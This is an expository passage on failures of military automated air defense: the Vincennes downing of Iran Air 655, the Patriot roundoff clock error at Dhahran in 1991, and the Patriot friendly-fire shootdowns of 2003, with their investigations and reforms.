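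Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the Aegis tapes with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes record the aircraft's position, altitude and transponder code second by second, and the buttons that most operators pressed. They do not show what Captain Will Rogers and the two officers advising him had on their displays. Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which was in charge of American forces in the Gulf, so he was not an outsider. He also had no access to the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

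### The seven minutes of the flight

The cruiser Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and Iranian gunboats had been attacking merchant ships. At about 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, the cruiser's helicopter reported fire from one group of boats. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery approached at high speed and opened fire at 10:13.

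The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian fighters had also taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, during a sea battle in April. American ships had standing orders to label every aircraft leaving Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

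Two petty officers in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fought the ship, were especially important. The identification supervisor checked transponder codes, and the tactical information coordinator reported on air tracks over the internal voice circuit. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time in Iran | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did, reported or later recalled |
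|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new track over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet, with code 6760 | An operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor announced a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
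| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire. One operator later recalled that the aircraft had begun to descend |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The tactical information coordinator called out ranges and soon a falling altitude |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key. Operators later recalled altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles left the ship |
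| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit the airliner |

Rogers had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. During that time a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. To aim the other gun at the boats, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, and books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center.

### A military code from the airfield

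Transponders answer queries in several modes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, while Mode II is military. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could answer in Mode II. Yet at 10:20 the identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty reconstructed the probable error:

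1. The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas. A separate unit on the console then accepted transponder replies only from a window around that location.
2. The window did not follow the aircraft. An operator had to move it by hand, and the supervisor left it in place for almost 90 seconds, so it still covered the airfield after the airliner had gone.
3. A layer of air over the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. A reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore reach the ship.
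4. The unit displayed this code while the supervisor was following the airliner, and the supervisor connected the two.

Nobody has identified the parked aircraft, so this remains an inference, though it fits the console settings and the weather. Fogarty also suggested that the crew might have confused Mode II code 1100 with Mode I code 11, which an Iranian C-130 transport was sending. But the C-130 took off at about the time the Vincennes fired its missiles, so this could explain confused memories better than it explains the first report.

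After the supervisor's call, another operator typed "F-14" next to the track on the large shared screens, which made a human guess look like data from the system. Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, which would have been independent confirmation. Fogarty thought it probably had, but the operator in that room denied it.

The crew checked the airline schedule and did not find the flight. *The Fog of War*, a Naval History and Heritage Command account, gives reasons including the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the airliner's departure 27 minutes behind schedule. Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was 3 or 4 miles from the center of its airway, because commercial flights in the Gulf had normally kept to the centerline. The airway was 20 miles wide, so the aircraft was well inside it,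 but the large screen in front of one of the captain's advisers showed the airway as a single line. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the report, but nobody pursued it.

### Climbing or descending

The four large screens in front of the commanders showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its current altitude. An officer had to read the altitude from a number on a small console display. No arrow or word indicated whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the officer had to remember the previous number and compare the two.

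Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on an experienced air warfare officer in the next seat. That officer accepted the tactical information coordinator's reports of a descent without checking the console directly ahead, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." The coordinator's display should also have shown a steady climb.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They proposed scenario fulfillment. As Fogarty used the term, the coordinator had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The evidence for this was circumstantial:

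- The false altitude reports came after the F-14 identification and made the aircraft seem more threatening.
- The coordinator was agitated, used every free moment on the voice circuit to warn the commanders, and was shouting by the end.
- Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from the coordinator.

The medical team arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". The theory is plausible, but it would fit almost any mistake that made the aircraft look more hostile. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator called out the falling range and listeners mistook it for altitude, or that the coordinator mixed up the two numbers. Some testimony probably reflected later events. An air controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet,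 an altitude the wreckage passed through about half a minute after the missile hit.

*The Vincennes incident*, a paper based on Fogarty's unclassified data, examines whether the crew confused two track numbers. The Vincennes had first assigned the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared its radar data with the Vincennes over a radio link, assigned the same aircraft 4131. The computers merged the two tracks under 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then looked up the airliner's old number would have received data on the wrong aircraft.

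At least one operator called up 4474 at 10:22, for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it was about 380. The match is suggestive, but Fogarty's timeline does not show the tactical information coordinator making this mistake. Fogarty rejected a mix-up in the data link because the computers never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once, but this does not rule out a person typing in the old number.

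Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because the first such report had reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rogers might have fired anyway for those reasons, but a clear report of a climb would have removed one of the strongest signs of an attack. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful clues that an aircraft was harmless.

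### Warnings the pilots may not have recognized

Crowe told reporters at first that the airliner had ignored seven warnings. According to UPI (1988), the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that the aircraft could not have received any of them because the ship had sent them on a military frequency. Another four went out on 121.5 megahertz, the civilian distress frequency. Iran Air had told its crews to monitor that frequency at all times, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to do so during the climb.

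A pilot who was listening would still have had to recognize that the warning was for his aircraft. The Vincennes did not know the flight number, so it addressed an "unknown aircraft" or "unidentified aircraft" by its course, speed and location. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* calls it uncertain whether the pilots could quickly have understood that the messages were for them. The last civilian warning came from the Sides, about a minute before impact, and appears to have included the transponder code, which would have been a much better clue to which aircraft was meant.

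The airliner's failure to answer challenges was weak evidence of hostility, but recent experience made it look stronger. American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the month before the incident, only two of them to commercial aircraft. The Vincennes also had only one radio for civilian frequencies, which the crew kept on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. Switching could take an hour, so they could not listen to the airliner's routine conversation with air traffic control.

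### What the Sides saw

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew read a civilian code beginning with 67 and saw the aircraft climb to about 11,000 feet. Two crew members testified that they had identified it as a commercial flight and told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing this. Another witness described people shouting about a commercial aircraft.

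The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat and turned to an Iranian patrol plane farther west. This shows that a crew could read the data correctly under pressure, but the two captains were not in the same position. The airliner was flying past the Sides and straight toward the Vincennes, which was also fighting the boats. The other reasons the captain of the Sides had included the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and these would have applied even if it had been an F-14. Rogers never learned of the doubts aboard the Sides.

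### The captain and the disputed waters

In his first statement, printed in the Los Angeles Times as *Reagan's Statement on Gulf* (1988), President Ronald Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action". Fogarty found no negligence and wrote that Iran shared the blame because it had let an airliner fly toward a battle without warning the pilots. Crowe went further and held Iran principally responsible. Crist had censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice.

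Fogarty's full report includes findings that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the surface battle and that the ship's helicopter had flown within three miles of Oman. Both findings are blanked out in the version that the U.S. Department of Defense released in 1988. Two of the cruiser's radio warnings to the airliner had placed the ship in international waters.

Journalists later made the ship's presence in Iranian waters a central part of their case against the Navy. In "Sea of Lies", published in Newsweek in July 1992, John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Pentagon of a cover-up. Crowe later acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters, according to the Fandom wiki article *Iran Air Flight 655*. The fuller investigation confirms the location but does not settle whether Rogers was wrong to be there. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers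 into Iranian waters if they still posed an imminent threat. When Rogers asked to open fire, almost half an hour after the shots near the helicopter, the regional commander asked whether the boats were leaving, and the Vincennes reported that they were approaching.

Critics have a good argument that Rogers helped create the conditions for the mistake. Without the gunfight, he could have given the aircraft more attention and would have had less reason to connect it with an attack. Aggression is a weaker explanation for his decision to fire at the airliner. He had permission to shoot at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was much closer, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

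Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. The evidence points to a mistake, since the crew spoke of an F-14 throughout and reported afterward that they had destroyed one. *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), submitted to the International Court of Justice, reproduces the ICAO council's 1989 resolution, which attributed the "accidental destruction" to events and errors in identification. The two governments settled Iran's lawsuit in 1996.

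### Correct data, wrong conclusion

In August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summarized leaked findings that cleared Aegis and blamed its operators. Fogarty did conclude that the system had worked as designed, and that Captain Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. The crew believed one another over correct data that were available to them, whereas people in experiments on automation bias deferred to a mistaken machine.

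Aegis could not have told the crew that the aircraft was an airliner. Its radar did not show an object's size, and military aircraft could also send Mode III codes. Crowe noted that identifying the type of aircraft had always been left to people. Aegis gave the correct location, climb and code for the aircraft, but under the standing order it had already been labeled an assumed enemy, and removing the crew from the decision would not have changed that label.

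The displays made mistakes easy to make and hard to notice. Fogarty recommended both an option to show altitude on the large screens and a transponder window that followed the selected aircraft. During a visit to an Aegis mock-up, Crowe found it hard to pick out the crucial information, and he wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

The crew's organization also removed a check. Rogers had made the officer seated next to him his main adviser on air threats, and that officer also had to report to headquarters by radio. The ship's regular air warfare position went to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for it. In the last two minutes, this officer repeatedly pressed buttons in the wrong order, while another operator asked more than 20 times for authority to aim a guidance radar at the aircraft. Too many people were using the main voice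 circuit, which made it harder to pass information. Stress probably made these problems worse, but a calmer crew would still have had poor displays and a weak system for checking reports.

### Research on decisions under stress

The Vincennes had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the Navy sent it there early. In a large exercise near the Philippines, its crew had practiced picking out attackers from other aircraft, but mainly with Mode IV, the encrypted signal that identifies friendly aircraft. That practice was poor preparation for telling an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, because neither would answer in that mode. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones flew like commercial aircraft, and a study of how stress affects crews on complex warships.

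The Office of Naval Research then sponsored a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, traces the program to the Vincennes and to the USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had hit in 1987. The captain of the Stark had made the opposite error by not firing at an aircraft that was about to attack, so teaching crews to wait longer would not have solved the problem.

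TADMUS researchers put teams through simulated air defense scenarios, varying the workload and the ambiguity of the data. They studied training and better displays separately at first, then together. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display for the officers who decide whether to fire. In tests using crowded coastal peacekeeping scenarios, even experienced officers were not well served by the existing equipment.

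The prototype was designed around two ways people make such decisions. Officers often recognize a situation from experience and act on the familiar pattern. When the pattern is unclear, they build a story that explains the evidence. Both methods are fast, and both can lead to scenario fulfillment if the first interpretation is wrong. The new displays therefore brought the relevant data together and let officers compare several explanations of what an aircraft was doing. McCarthy and colleagues worked on a trainer that crews could use aboard their own ships, because budget cuts, smaller crews and more time overseas had increased the need for training at sea.

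## Patriot missile failures: Dhahran in 1991 and Iraq in 2003

In the best-known failures of the US Army's Patriot system, the computer was wrong, whereas on the Vincennes the crew misread correct data from the computer. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet after misidentifying them as missiles, killing three airmen.

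### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Patriot's designers built it for use in Europe, to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound and to move every few hours. In the Gulf War, crews ran it for days at fixed sites to stop Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, the battery guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached.

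The battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, saw on a monitor in an underground bunker that the battery's radar was not tracking the missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks about two miles from the base. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on internal Army documents, reports 28 dead and 98 wounded and calls it the most devastating Iraqi attack of the war.

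The battery did not fire because the Scud had failed a check that Patriot used to confirm its targets:

1. The radar searched its whole beam and detected an object that resembled a Scud.
2. The computer predicted where the object would be next from its speed, its direction and the time of the last detection.
3. The computer then examined only the echoes from a limited area around that position, called the range gate.
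4. An echo inside the gate confirmed the Scud. If there was none, the computer treated the first detection as a false alarm.

At Dhahran the prediction was wrong, and the missile was outside the gate. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) adds that the crew were expecting the Scud, because a unit farther forward had tracked it as it passed, but saw no sign of it on their screens.

### The arithmetic of the clock error

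Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart and stored the count as a whole number. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 is a fraction that never ends, as 1/3 is in decimal:

$$\tfrac{1}{10} = 0.0001100110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value was slightly too small. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 article by a computer scientist, shows that the published errors fit a value cut off after 23 binary digits:

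$$0.00011001100110011001100_2 = 0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20})$$

Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and the total error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.3433 \text{ seconds}$$

Published figures for the resulting distance differ because they are based on different speeds. GAO lists a shift of 687 meters, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere it gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 meters per second, which would make the shift about 575 meters. Both distances are consistent with Skeel's "more than half a kilometer."

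The assumed speed does not affect whether the battery could have tracked the Scud. Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours, and Army officials told GAO that Patriot would lose track of a Scud when the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it reached 50 percent after about 20 hours. The percentages below are calculated from the Israeli measurement, and the other figures are GAO's.

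| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (meters) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

### A correction in only some of the places

The clock error should have been harmless by itself. To predict a missile's next position, the computer needs the time between two radar detections, not the time since the last restart. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the true times of the two detections and ε the relative error, 2⁻²⁰. If the computer converts both times in the same slightly wrong way, nearly all of the error cancels:

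$$(1-\varepsilon)t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (1-\varepsilon)(t_2 - t_1)$$

For detections one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimeters.

Skeel found that an improvement to the software had upset this balance. The original program was about 20 years old, and programmers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate way of converting the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not put it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one:

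$$t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)t_1 = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

The last term is the total error since the restart. After 100 hours, the computer overestimated the time between detections by a third of a second and searched for the Scud too far along its path. The old conversion would have worked if the programmers had kept it everywhere.

Skeel does not say who supplied this explanation, and GAO, which checked the relevant parts of the program, describes only the loss of precision. But GAO's figures support the explanation, because two equal errors could not have produced a shift that grew with running time.

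### A vague warning and a late fix

The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released a new version of the software with a correction on 16 February. They assumed that no other crews were running Patriot for eight hours or more at a time, and they did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking Scuds. The calculation was simple, since a 20 percent shift after eight hours implies a 50 percent shift after 20 hours.

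On 21 February 1991 the Patriot project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming. The office did not specify how long a run would cause the problem. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

The new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport, and Saǧlam adds that the shipment did not have the highest delivery priority.

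The clock error certainly existed, but nobody recorded its effect on the night of the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided not to use portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the problem from their data. Army investigators called the error the most likely explanation but concluded that the exact reason would never be known for sure. Their explanation is very strong, because a battery that had been running for five times the limit should have lost track of the Scud.

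Correct tracking might not have saved the soldiers, because Patriot may rarely have destroyed Scuds. The Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, and later reduced the number to 24. A congressional study found that the best evidence supported between zero and four interceptions, its director told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). According to Hawley, the Army nevertheless came out of the war very pleased with Patriot, which led it to trust the automatic mode too much.

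### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the 2003 invasion, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a friendly jet was mainly in danger if Patriot misidentified it as a missile.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses.

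Patriot classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. Its programmed criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery also queried the aircraft's IFF transponder in the encrypted Mode 4 and received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. Ground staff had checked the equipment before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. There was no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any query during the mission.

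The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although loading the codes would not have helped if the power failure had stopped the Tornado from responding in any mode.

The crew had little chance of identifying the Tornado any other way. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery to reach battalion headquarters. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

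The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired on its own. The board said that the crew launched the missile, but did not say whether Patriot was in automatic or semi-automatic mode.

The British board put the time available at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

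The American investigation described the cause more narrowly. A Defense Department news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The British board agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, but considered the rules inadequate. It also listed as causes an approach route planned without regard to the Patriot batteries and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

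### The American F-16, 24 March 2003

The next day, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. According to a Central Command statement reported by Fox News, the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, and the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The pilot apparently mistook the radar for an Iraqi one.

Much less is known about what happened inside the Patriot battery. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had been preparing to fire, but Central Command's statement mentioned only the radar lock. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that Patriot radars had locked on to several other allied aircraft. The aircrews maneuvered to escape and called radar planes to get the batteries to stop.

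StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gives the only detailed account of the operating mode. It claims, without citing a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently recognized the F-16 as friendly through its IFF. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, recalled that people at the site mistook the explosion of the F-16's missile for a mortar attack, according to an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The story about taking cover may be a garbled version of this. It is unclear how the battery classified the jet and how long its crew had to decide, and its communications are also unclear.

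### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as it was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot crews thought they were firing at an Iraqi ballistic missile.

Patriot crews had been seeing false missiles on their screens since before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004) describes an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a battalion command post in Kuwait and shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them. In an internal report, the Army later acknowledged that a battery in Jordan had already had the same problem and that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

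After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the shootdown then unfolded as follows:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
2. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement.
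3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that steers itself into its target in the last part of the flight. There was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it homed in on White's jet.

Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In this account, one battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and reported it to the command center, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading for its own position. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study quoted by Brookings,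 an operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny".

Hawley's version is probably closer to what happened at the controls, because Riggs's Army sources also described an automatic launch set off by an order to bring up the launchers. The official summary may treat that as an order to fire because it had the same effect. If so, the standby rule meant that a command that sounded like preparation was in effect the decision to fire.

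The origin of the false track is less certain. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) presents a theory from Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals and their computers had then linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft. This fits Hawley's account of interference, but neither the Army nor Raytheon confirmed it. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators had no full record of what the crews had seen.

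None of these accounts mentions a fault in White's transponder. Riggs's sources said the radars were correctly showing friendly aircraft in the area at the time. If the missile track was false, a correct IFF reply from the jet would not necessarily have removed the track from the screen.

The communications links also worked, which let the mistake spread. The batteries and the command center treated one another's reports as confirmation, though their errors were probably related. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the whole decision took seconds, and Patriot fired before anyone checked.

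According to Riggs's sources, another battery, about 100 miles farther south, had more time. Its officers saw the second F/A-18 in White's flight turn into a missile on their screen. They had orders to launch, but they stopped to examine the flight data and held fire. The following day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with headquarters. Its officers had authority to fire but did nothing because they no longer trusted the system.

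### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in a classified report and published a short summary. It judged the missile defense "a substantial success". Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Central Command told Arms Control Today that Patriot also held fire against six others because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

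The board counted the F-16's attack as a third case of friendly fire, along with the two shootdowns. It often had too little data to determine exact causes, but it found three broad weaknesses:

- Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.
- Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes could not reliably share and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion.
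- Patriot's operation was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. Instead, the 41,000 coalition sorties outnumbered the nine missile attacks by more than 4,000 to one.

Patriot's error rate depends on what the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft are compared with. With about 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per occasion was tiny. But Hawley notes that American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Both calculations are correct, but the second is more useful to an officer deciding whether to believe a missile warning.

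The crews also had other evidence that an attack on their radars was unlikely. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. The crew that fired at the Tornado on the third night of the invasion could not be sure that Iraqi aircraft would stay grounded, but the rules they were following did not take the lack of flights into account.

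### Crews who trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot crews had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

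Hawley, who led the study, traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the fault and expected operators to compensate for it, but nobody tested whether they could. Information about the fault did not reach the training courses or battle procedures. After 1991 the Army also shortened training and used less experienced crews.

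In the remaining training, crews practiced fixed sequences until they could perform them quickly, and the Army judged them ready on that basis. Its board of inquiry criticized these "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Under its personnel rules, the Army also put inexperienced soldiers in important positions and moved them on before they became proficient.

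Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But others reached similar conclusions. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, had already named training as a possible contributor to the friendly-fire incidents, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control.

Better training would not have fixed the silent transponder or the poor communications that the battery faced when it shot down the Tornado. In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), McCarthy stresses that the battery depended on a single means of identification, Mode 4, which failed. Ordinary crews could also catch an error when they had time to look at the data, as the southern battery did when it spared the second F/A-18.

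### A missed missile and invented ones

At Dhahran, having a human in the loop offered no protection because the computer had discarded its detection of the real missile before the crew could approve or veto anything. Operators who distrusted the automation more would still have seen empty screens. In 2003, the screens showed missiles that did not exist, and an operator with time and a second source of information could have stopped the launch.

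Correcting the clock made Patriot better at tracking Scuds without making it more likely to mistake an aircraft for one. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would have reduced false warnings, but Patriot might then have missed an unfamiliar weapon. The British board thought that risk worth taking in Iraq, where the enemy's weapons were largely known.

Better communications are also only a partial remedy. A link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado by giving the battery information it lacked, but in the F/A-18 case, links between units spread the same kind of error and made it more convincing.

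### Reforms

The RAF's reviewing commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF after takeoff. Both measures addressed a fault that the Tornado's crew could not have noticed.

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. This protected aircraft, but asking permission could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested in that war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

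The Army's later rule requiring manual mode against aircraft would not have applied to either shootdown, because Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where White was flying.

The Army also rewrote much of the software and tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a battery's van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, modeled partly on the combat information centers of Aegis cruisers. In a 2006 test, crews using the new arrangement still shot at simulated friendly aircraft all too often and repeated many of the human errors of 2003. Hawley attributed this partly to poor preparation, because the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required skill level. Those who requested the software's release to units mostly ignored these problems.

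Training did improve in one important respect, as instructors now taught crews that Patriot could be wrong and how to question its classifications, using situations like those of 2003. But courses did not become much longer, and Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Patriot has since been suspected in the loss of friendly aircraft in Ukraine and Kuwait.

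## Automatic guns and uncrewed aircraft out of control

Patriot crews could at least see a track before an interceptor launched, but Phalanx, the radar-directed gun on warships, can open fire without anyone pressing a button. One such gun killed an officer on a neighboring American ship in 1989. A much deadlier accident at Lohatla, South Africa, in 2007 became famous as the work of a robot cannon, although the crew had set the gun to manual. Uncrewed aircraft usually get out of control when the radio link to the pilot fails and the aircraft flies on.

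### How Phalanx fires by itself

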